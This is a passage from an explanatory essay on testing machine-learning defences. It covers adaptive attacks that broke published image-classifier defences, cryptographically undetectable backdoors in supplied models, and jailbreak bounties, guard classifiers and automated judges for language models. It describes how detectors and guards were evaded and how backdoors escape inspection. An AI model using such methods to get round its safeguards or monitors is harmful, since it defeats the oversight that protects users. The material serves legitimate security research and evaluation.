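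Two of the nine defences were as robust as their designers had claimed, and both used adversarial training. The one by Madry and colleagues had 47 per cent accuracy under attack in this test and has 44.04 per cent on the RobustBench list in 2026. Years of better attacks have lowered the estimate by only about three points, which suggests that a test can give a lasting estimate if the tester attacks hard enough.

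### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues collected the lessons of failed evaluations in a checklist. They ask designers to try as hard as they can to break their own finished defence. They also ask designers to state a threat model in which the attacker knows how the defence works, and to release the code and the trained classifier. A defence may rely on a secret, as encryption relies on its keys, but only if the designer can easily replace the secret and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system.

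Many of the items are checks on the attack. The table gives some of them.

| What the tester should find | What to suspect otherwise |
|---|---|
| Doubling the number of steps does not raise the success rate | The attack stopped too early |
| A larger budget raises the success rate, eventually to 100 per cent | The attack gets stuck |
| Attacks that use gradients beat those that do not | Gradient masking |
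| 10,000 random changes to a picture succeed less often than the white-box attack | The white-box attack is too weak |
| The attack succeeds when the defence's random choices are held fixed | The attack mishandles the randomness |
| A new attack breaks defences already known to be weak | The attack has a fault |

Carlini and colleagues also recommend counting success picture by picture. If one attack fools the classifier on 40 of 100 pictures and a second fools it on a different 40, its accuracy is 60 per cent against either attack alone but only 20 per cent against an attacker who can use both.

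Some of these checks depend on the application. An attacker who can change an image without limit should always defeat an image classifier, since they can replace the whole picture, so a success rate below 100 per cent suggests a faulty attack. But a malware author who can add code but not remove it may never get past a detector whose score cannot fall when a program gains features. In that case a lower success rate is no evidence of a faulty attack. Schwinn and colleagues find the check hard to use on language models too, because even unconstrained attacks on them currently need a lot of manual work.

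The first item on the list is a warning not to follow the list mindlessly. Carlini and colleagues call the items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They think some useless defences probably satisfy every item, and they note that some of the strongest known defences, including that of Madry and colleagues, don't satisfy them all.

### Thirteen more defences

An attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, using everything they know about it and limited only by the threat model. Hardly any designers tested their defences this way in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by early 2020. That year, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) and circumvented all of them. The designers of twelve confirmed the results.

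The original testers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. One defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of a neural network and sets the rest to zero. Its designers meant this to make the gradient useless, because a tiny change to the picture switches many signals on or off and the loss changes abruptly. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the general slope of the loss by averaging over 20,000 random points around each picture. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had a reported accuracy of 50.0 per cent, which the new attack reduced to 0.16 per cent. Sampling error cannot explain this gap, since it would be about one percentage point with 10,000 pictures, the size of the CIFAR-10 test set.

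Another defence was a detector that adds noise to a picture and rejects the picture if the classifier's scores change suspiciously. It can detect the usual attacks because they produce pictures that the classifier labels with abnormally high or very low confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each picture until its scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. An improved version of this attack reduced the detection rate from the 71.4 per cent reported by the designers to zero.

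One team had tested its defence with a non-standard version of PGD. At one budget, this version succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time with one loss function and over 32 per cent with another. The two normally differ by a few points. Tramèr and colleagues read the code and found that it left out the step that keeps only the sign of each gradient component. The team told them the omission was intentional. A new attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero without triggering the detector.

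The table shows some of the results from both years. The attacker could change each colour value by about 8 steps out of 255.

| Defence | Reported accuracy | After the re-test | Re-tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
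| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Adversarially trained detectors added to a classifier | 30% | 11% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Adversarially trained detectors alone | 55% | 37% | Tramèr and colleagues |

Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the sample is not random. Their re-tests discredit the evidence that the designers had offered, but the researchers do not claim that the underlying ideas are worthless.

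These failures happened on a fixed test problem, with small changes to standard images. The re-testers needed to understand each defence, but not any application. Tramèr and colleagues describe the difficulty in an informal theorem, which says that for any given attack, somebody can build a weak defence that stops it. They infer that no automated tool can ever assess robustness comprehensively. Earlier tests of four of the same defences used AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, which only partly succeeded against two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely.

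### Rating the attacks

An attack may fail because it is poor, so it makes sense to measure the quality of attacks. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, a program that measures the quality of attacks that use gradients. It runs every attack on the same classifiers and allows each attack the same number of queries and gradient calculations. For each classifier, it plots accuracy against the attack budget, as in a security curve.

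A single curve then combines the results of all the attacks on a classifier, showing the lowest accuracy any of them achieved at each budget. An attack's local optimality depends on the area between its own curve and this combined one. A score of 1 means the two curves coincide, and a larger gap gives a lower score. Global optimality is the average of local optimality over all the classifiers, so an attack that works well on only one kind of network gets a low score.

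Cinà and colleagues report results for 102 attacks on nine networks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A handful of attacks, including Auto-PGD, consistently did best, but the same attack could perform very differently in different software libraries. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD had an optimality of 90.9 per cent in one library and 26 per cent in another. They attribute such differences to details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss function. A report that a classifier withstood Auto-PGD is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the library and these details.

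The optimality score compares attacks with each other, because nobody knows the true worst case. If a new defence masks its gradients from all 102 attacks, the best of them still scores close to 1 and the classifier looks secure. AttackBench can help testers identify and avoid faulty tools, but an attack's high score on known networks doesn't guarantee that it will be effective against an unfamiliar defence.

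More recent work tries to detect masking automatically. Talluri reports that the first stage of his 2026 testing program finds 92 per cent of cases. However, he chose the threshold to reach that figure on twelve known cases, and he doesn't report a test on any others. The program's main sign of masking is a large average gradient, which is a strange choice. Croce and Hein found a classifier whose gradients were almost all zero. That classifier would pass on this signal alone, though the program's two other signals might catch it.

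Talluri also offers a quick score that measures how far apart a classifier keeps the classes internally. On ten CIFAR-10 classifiers, he reports a rank correlation of 0.82 between this score and full AutoAttack results, but the values in his table give 0.87, with 42 of the 45 pairs in the same order. A quick score is most useful for a new defence that looks secure but isn't. The ten classifiers are established entries from RobustBench, and none is a clear example of such a defence.

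Tramèr and colleagues had fixed tools in mind when they ruled out automation. An AI agent that reads a defence's code and designs its own attack would be a different kind of tool. Talluri reports that Nicholas Carlini and others tested such agents in 2025. The best one solved 75 per cent of simplified exercises but broke only 13 per cent of defences in their original research code. AI systems have become much more capable since then, so these figures are probably out of date.

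### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The weaknesses described so far were accidental. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a supplier who creates a weakness on purpose. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret method for getting any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount. It can sell this service to applicants. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on its own records, but it also needs to know whether such a backdoor exists.

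Let h be the classifier that honest training would produce, and h̃ the one that the company delivers. The company keeps a secret key to h̃, and anyone with the key can change any input x into a nearby input x′ for which h̃ gives the opposite answer. Goldwasser and colleagues call this backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish h̃ from h. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the classifier.

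If the assessor can only submit inputs and see the answers, a supplier can provably put an undetectable backdoor into any classifier. The method uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. Roughly, the classifier behaves normally unless the small details of an input contain a valid signature. Without the key, it is infeasible to find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, as *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes. These functions are easy to calculate and hard to reverse, and most cryptography depends on them.

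An assessor who can read the program might notice the signature check, so Goldwasser and colleagues also consider an assessor who sees every weight and all the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that a guarantee against this assessor is strictly stronger, because they can run every black-box test and also inspect the inside. The proofs for this case cover only particular training methods. One of these, random Fourier features, first transforms the data with randomly chosen waves. The supplier trains exactly as agreed but draws the "random" numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is infeasible. Under a different assumption, detection is also infeasible for certain random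 networks with one hidden layer.

These white-box results cover networks very different from the classifiers that most organisations buy. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) objects that they need single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, unlike ordinary pre-trained networks. It also objects that nobody had tried the construction on a real architecture. Later researchers extended the white-box guarantee to larger networks with a technique for scrambling programs, but the technique is still far too slow to use.

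Goldwasser and colleagues see their work as a serious obstacle to certifying robustness. Suppose a training method produced a classifier h with no adversarial examples, and a supplier could use an undetectable backdoor to produce a second classifier, h̃. Every input to h̃ would then have an adversarial example, so a sound and efficient certification method must reject h̃. Since it cannot distinguish h̃ from h, it must almost always reject h too. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it changes the classifier instead of certifying the original. Its certificate holds even if the base classifier is backdoored, but only within the certified radius. A supplier who knows how much noise the buyer will add can design a backdoor that requires a change larger than that radius.

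No set of test results can therefore show an outside assessor that an untrusted supplier has left no backdoor. The assessor also needs evidence about how the supplier trained the classifier. In principle, the supplier could prove that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data, using random numbers the buyer provided. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that such proofs take considerably more work than the training itself, and don't help if the buyer is also paying for the supplier's expertise in choosing the method. A little further training by the buyer may not remove a backdoor, since Goldwasser and colleagues show that the signature backdoor can survive it.

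The results are less troubling when the attacker does not have the supplier's key. If nobody without the key can find an input on which the two classifiers differ, a spammer who can only send queries cannot find one either. Testing can still provide evidence of how well the classifier resists that spammer. An organisation that trains its own classifier with its own random numbers does not have to trust a supplier.

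### How much a failed attack is worth

Those who rely on tests can reply that people judge most security by failed attacks, even in cryptography. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist or that the lattice problem is hard. Cryptographers believe both largely because capable people have long tried to solve such problems and failed. Someone who rejects all evidence of this kind has little reason to accept the assumptions behind the backdoor theorems.

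The comparison also shows that evidence about classifiers has often lacked long, independent testing. A widely used cipher has faced years of attacks from people who had no part in its design, whereas many defences for classifiers had been tested only by their designers, and only in the time it took to write a paper.

A failed attack is strong evidence for a defence only if it would probably have succeeded against an ineffective one. Suppose that one new defence in ten works and that a working defence always passes the test. If nine in ten ineffective defences also pass, a defence that passes has only an 11 per cent chance of working. If one in ten ineffective defences passes, the chance is 53 per cent, and if one in a hundred does, it is 92 per cent. Testers can estimate how often ineffective defences pass by trying their methods on defences that others have already broken, as Carlini and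 colleagues advise. The estimate will be too low for defences that fail in a new way.

A report on such tests would need to include at least the following:

- The threat model, including the attack budget and the reasons for believing that real attackers will stay within it.
- Attacks designed for this particular defence, preferably by people who did not build it and would gain from breaking it.
- Results for a range of budgets, counting an input as safe only if every attack on it failed.
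- The checks that the attacks had converged, and their results against defences known to be weak.
- The attempts that failed and the reasons the testers think they failed, with enough code for others to continue.
- Who trained the classifier, on what data, and who could have altered it since.

The date of a test also matters, because attacks improve. Talluri's review describes a group of defences that clean images with diffusion models, networks that turn noise into pictures. The reported robustness of these defences fell sharply in 2025, when researchers calculated the gradients correctly and tested enough random draws.

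Tramèr and colleagues had to make such a judgement themselves. They had expected one defence to survive, the detectors in the last two rows of the results table. Their attacks lowered its accuracy to 11 and 37 per cent and then stopped making progress. They thought further large reductions unlikely because the defence and the attacks were both simple, the defence showed no signs of masking, and using twice as many steps with ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. They stress that this conclusion is empirical, and in an exercise at the end of the paper they ask whether readers can reduce the accuracy further.

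## Classifiers that guard general-purpose AI systems

A guard classifier screens what people type into a general-purpose language model, what the model answers, or both, and blocks whatever the developer has forbidden. The model's users may be writing novels, fixing software or revising for a chemistry exam, in any language and at almost any length, and an attacker can type anything these users can. In spam and malware detection, an assessor can work out what the attacker is able to change because a spammer's message has to sell something and a malicious program has to run. For a guard classifier, an assessor has no similar requirement to start from.

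The usual attack is a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to produce forbidden content despite its training and its guards.

### From written rules to a classifier

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has published one design in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The design starts from a "constitution", a written list of what the classifier should block and what it should allow. In the paper's example for chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes sample questions and answers for the entries, and software adds translated and reworded versions. The developers then train existing language models on the results to work as classifiers.

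One classifier checks the user's input. Another estimates, after each token (a word or part of a word) the model writes, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Setting the threshold involves the same trade-off as it does in a spam filter.

### Bounties, refusals and computing costs

Sharma and colleagues assessed these classifiers against only one kind of attacker, a person without expertise who wants help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a person needs detailed, correct answers to most of their questions and cannot tell good answers from bad ones, so an occasional success is of little use. The attack to worry about is therefore a universal jailbreak, one method that works on the vast majority of questions in the field.

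They invited 405 people to look for one, with rewards of up to $15,000, and about 183 took an active part. The testers had to get answers to ten set questions. A language model graded each answer against a list of points that an unguarded model's answers usually contained. An answer counted if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. The testers put in an estimated 4,720 hours (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions.

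That system was impractical, though, because it refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. A later version, with rules covering only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7 per cent more computation. It also cut the success rate of a large set of jailbreak attempts from 86 per cent to below 5 per cent. But Sharma and colleagues tested this version only with automated evaluations, so neither version was shown to both withstand human attackers and rarely refuse ordinary users.

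Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured both on the same system. Testers had found attacks that worked because neither of the old classifiers saw the whole conversation, so the new design judges the question and the answer together. To save computing, a linear probe checks all traffic first. It adds up weighted numbers from the guarded model's internal calculations, much as a linear spam filter adds up the weights of words. This adds almost no computing because the model does those calculations anyway. About 5.5 per cent of traffic scores above the probe's threshold and goes on to a full classifier, and the system averages the two scores.

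The table shows the systems they compared. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight set questions and each of those answers scores at least half as high as the unguarded model's.

| System | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
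| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The reduction in computation is far better established than the gain in security. At the oldest system's rate, testers would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, and they would find one or none by chance about 12 per cent of the time. Even this calculation assumes that the queries are independent, whereas a tester usually refines one idea over many queries. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the rewards partway through the series.

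Testing hours need to be interpreted with similar care. In about 1,736 hours of testing, nobody got the final system to give all eight answers at half the level of detail an unguarded system would give. Nobody in the bounty programme managed this against the third system in the table either, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. Total hours also don't show how long any one person kept trying. The 4,720 hours of the 2025 programme average about 26 per active tester, while the one universal attack on the second system took 100 hours to find.

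The refusal rate of 0.05 per cent comes from a month of real traffic and amounts to 500 refusals in every million queries. Sharma and colleagues saw a larger rise in refusals on chemistry questions, so a chemistry teacher should expect more refusals than the average user.

OpenAI uses similar layers for its GPT-6 Astra model. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) lists the model's own refusals, classifiers around the model, and later analysis to detect abuse. On OpenAI's set of jailbreaks that ask for help with cyberattacks, Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover only the model's own refusals, so we don't know how many of the remaining 8.5 per cent the classifiers would stop. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI adds that it re-tests jailbreaks found in earlier periods and runs new automated attacks. The two companies'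 safeguards can't be ranked from these numbers because they concern different harms, attacks and parts of the system.

### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, argue that security problems of this kind are harder in every respect than the problem of securing image classifiers against small changes to an image.

Attacks on these classifiers are harder to define than attacks on image classifiers, because nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer. In the image problem, the attacker can make only small changes to an image, so that its original label stays correct. That limit doesn't apply to a guard classifier. It has to block weapons instructions whatever the user typed, so there is no original input to measure changes against. But without any limit, even trivial attacks count, such as asking a model to repeat a harmful text that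 the user already has. Somebody therefore has to decide which attacks reveal a real weakness.

Adversarial problems are harder to solve for these classifiers than for image classifiers. An attack on an image can follow the gradient of a loss function, but text changes in whole tokens and no loss function expresses "harmful". Automated attacks on text therefore optimize a proxy for harm, and Rando and colleagues report that skilled people still do better, so testers have no equivalent of AutoAttack. Defenders also have no bounded set of changes against which they could prove a classifier robust.

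Evaluation is harder partly because companies update commercial models without announcing it and may run them with several filters that outsiders cannot see. For example, Schwinn and colleagues note that some commercial models came to resist a published attack soon after it appeared, and it remains unclear whether the models had become more robust or the resistance depends on obscurity.

Evaluators must also decide whether each answer is harmful, and to save labour they usually give this task to another language model. Rando and colleagues object that these automated judges are less reliable than people and are open to attack. They also warn about judges that resemble the defence. If a guard classifier and a judge miss the same harmful answers, the guard can get a nearly perfect score despite those failures.

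### How far automated judges can be trusted

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit that Schwinn also worked on, compared four automated judges with human raters. The raters labelled 6,642 answers that four open-weight models gave under various attacks. They scored each answer from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful.

Three of the judges agreed with the raters only 51 to 59 per cent of the time. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, random guessing would agree 50 per cent of the time. Adding more judges did not help much, because they tended to misjudge the same answers. When all the other judges had misjudged an answer, each of these three was right only 17 to 30 per cent of the time.

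The audit measures agreement between judges as 1 − H(p), where p is the share of judges that call an answer harmful and

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Four judges in full agreement score 1, a three-to-one split scores 0.19, and an even split scores 0. For several kinds of request, the average score was close to 1 even though the judges were consistently wrong.

Such errors can change which attack looks strongest. The audit corrects an attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also consider harmful. If the reported success rate were 80 per cent and the judge's precision 40 per cent, the corrected rate would be 32 per cent. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected rate.

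The raters saw only answers that a fifth judge had already flagged, so these results do not mean that judges guess at random on everything a model writes. Filtering saved a great deal of work, since most attacks end in a refusal, but it removed the easy cases and kept those most likely to mislead a similar judge. The audit also cannot measure how many harmful answers the fifth judge missed, which is the error that would make a defence look too good.

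The grading in Anthropic's first bounty programme probably made the defence look weaker than it was. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful reports had mostly exploited the rubric grading rather than defeated the classifiers.

The two projects also judge harm differently. The audit's raters looked for willingness to comply, even if the instructions would not work, whereas the rubrics give credit for technical detail. A compliant answer full of mistakes would count as harmful in the audit but might fail the rubric.

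### Four objections

Some researchers welcome the difficulty. They say that the field has finally moved from an artificial problem to the real one, and that it could have invented limits for text but chose not to. Rando and colleagues see value both in exposing dangers in real systems and in advancing scientific understanding, and they ask researchers to say which of the two a paper is meant to do.

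Another objection is that a language model should be easier to guard than an image classifier. "Guacamole" is the right answer for some images and the wrong one for others, but a language model must never give instructions for explosives, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues reply that "never" is hard to define or test because the same knowledge can take many forms, including answers to a series of innocent-looking questions. The refusal rate of 44 per cent points to a further problem, which is that blocking is easy if the classifier may block too much, so the developer also has to specify what it must let through.

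Several imperfect layers might also reduce failures enough in practice. Rando and colleagues accept that layered systems, including Anthropic's, have clearly protected users. But they worry that outsiders cannot rigorously test a complicated and partly secret system, so the layers may make it appear safer while making it harder to understand.

Finally, newer models are harder to attack than older ones, which looks like progress. Rando and colleagues answer that this may hold for the average attack, but most models still produce harmful content under the worst attacks. The figures from Cunningham and colleagues fit both descriptions, since vulnerabilities were rare but determined experts still broke one of the systems. The disagreement is about whether to judge security by the existence of an attack or by the effort needed to find one. Effort seems the more informative measure for a system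 that nobody expects to be perfect. But a universal jailbreak, like an automated malware tool, can be reused without repeating the hours spent finding it.

### Tests without a judge

Schwinn and colleagues propose some tests that do not require judging harm. Testers could check only whether a model can be made to use slurs, which software detects far more reliably than harm in general. Or a developer could train a model to withhold a secret key unless the input contains a hidden trigger. Everybody would then know that a successful input exists, and anyone could check whether the model had revealed the key. Developers could test a guard classifier in the same way by having it guard the key, although recognising one known string is much easier than recognising weapons advice in any wording.

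They also want companies to give researchers access to fixed versions of their models for guaranteed periods, which would at least let two teams test the same version.

Schwinn and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to their proposal, which is that a simplified test may miss weaknesses that appear only in the whole system. Real systems combine input filters, output filters and account monitoring. People have bypassed leading models with simple methods that automated attacks had not found. Schwinn and colleagues also see an advantage for defenders of language models, because another classifier can check the text these models output. An image classifier outputs only a label, which leaves a second program little to inspect.

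Better reporting would help even without new tests. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, says that most evaluations of AI agents use a fixed attack strategy and most leave out false positives. A defence that stops 95 per cent of attacks but flags 40 per cent of legitimate behaviour is useless in practice, and readers cannot tell this from the first figure alone. Chu recommends reporting both rates, along with results against fixed and adaptive attackers.

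These complaints mostly don't apply to Anthropic's reports, because human testers adapt and both reports give refusal rates. OpenAI's figure of 91.5 per cent is hard to interpret on its own, because a model that refused every question about computer security would score 100 per cent.

### Which parts of the threat model survive

An assessor can still state the attacker's goal if the developer has chosen which harm to prevent. Unlike "make the model do something harmful", the goal "get detailed answers to most of these eight questions" is as definite as "get this advertisement into the inbox".

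A definite goal makes it possible to estimate an attacker's chance of success. Sharma and colleagues model a weapons project as a series of steps and assume the attacker gets a detailed answer at each step with probability 0.6 and a partial answer otherwise. If partial answers were worthless, the chance of completing ten steps would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. This calculation assumes the steps are independent, but a jailbreak that works on one question may well work on similar ones.

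Evaluators can also specify what the attacker knows. Sharma and colleagues described the system's architecture to their testers and, for most of the programme, told them after a first submission which answers had passed. But they keep some details of the method secret, so only the company can test the system against an attacker who knows everything about it.

Whether attackers can influence training is a factual question, but often only the developer can answer it. Anthropic collected its harmless examples from contractors rather than from users' conversations, so users cannot poison those examples by chatting. Poisoning of the language models underlying the classifiers is harder to rule out, because developers train such models on text from much of the internet.

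The list of changes the attacker may make to the input stays blank. Every system has a maximum input length, but it allows far too many possible texts to be a useful limit. The nearest substitute is a requirement that the output be good enough to use. Two attacks that Cunningham and colleagues examined lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 and 49 per cent, so an attacker who used them would have received worse answers. The gap between the two scores suggests that somebody could find an attack that reduces the quality of the answers less.

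Without a limit on changes to the input, developers measure the attack budget in queries, hours and reward money. Unlike counts of changed words or distances between inputs, hours and money apply to any harm and any system, and an assessor could plot a security curve against them. But an expert with automated tools can do more in an hour than a beginner can, so the curve would apply only to attackers like those the developer recruited.

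The assessor also needs a correct label for each exchange. A recipient can usually say whether an email is spam, but the correct label for a question about a toxin may depend on whether a pharmacologist or a poisoner is asking, and both may type the same words. A developer settles such cases in a written constitution. Another developer could reasonably settle them differently, and the same classifier would then have a different error rate on the same conversations.
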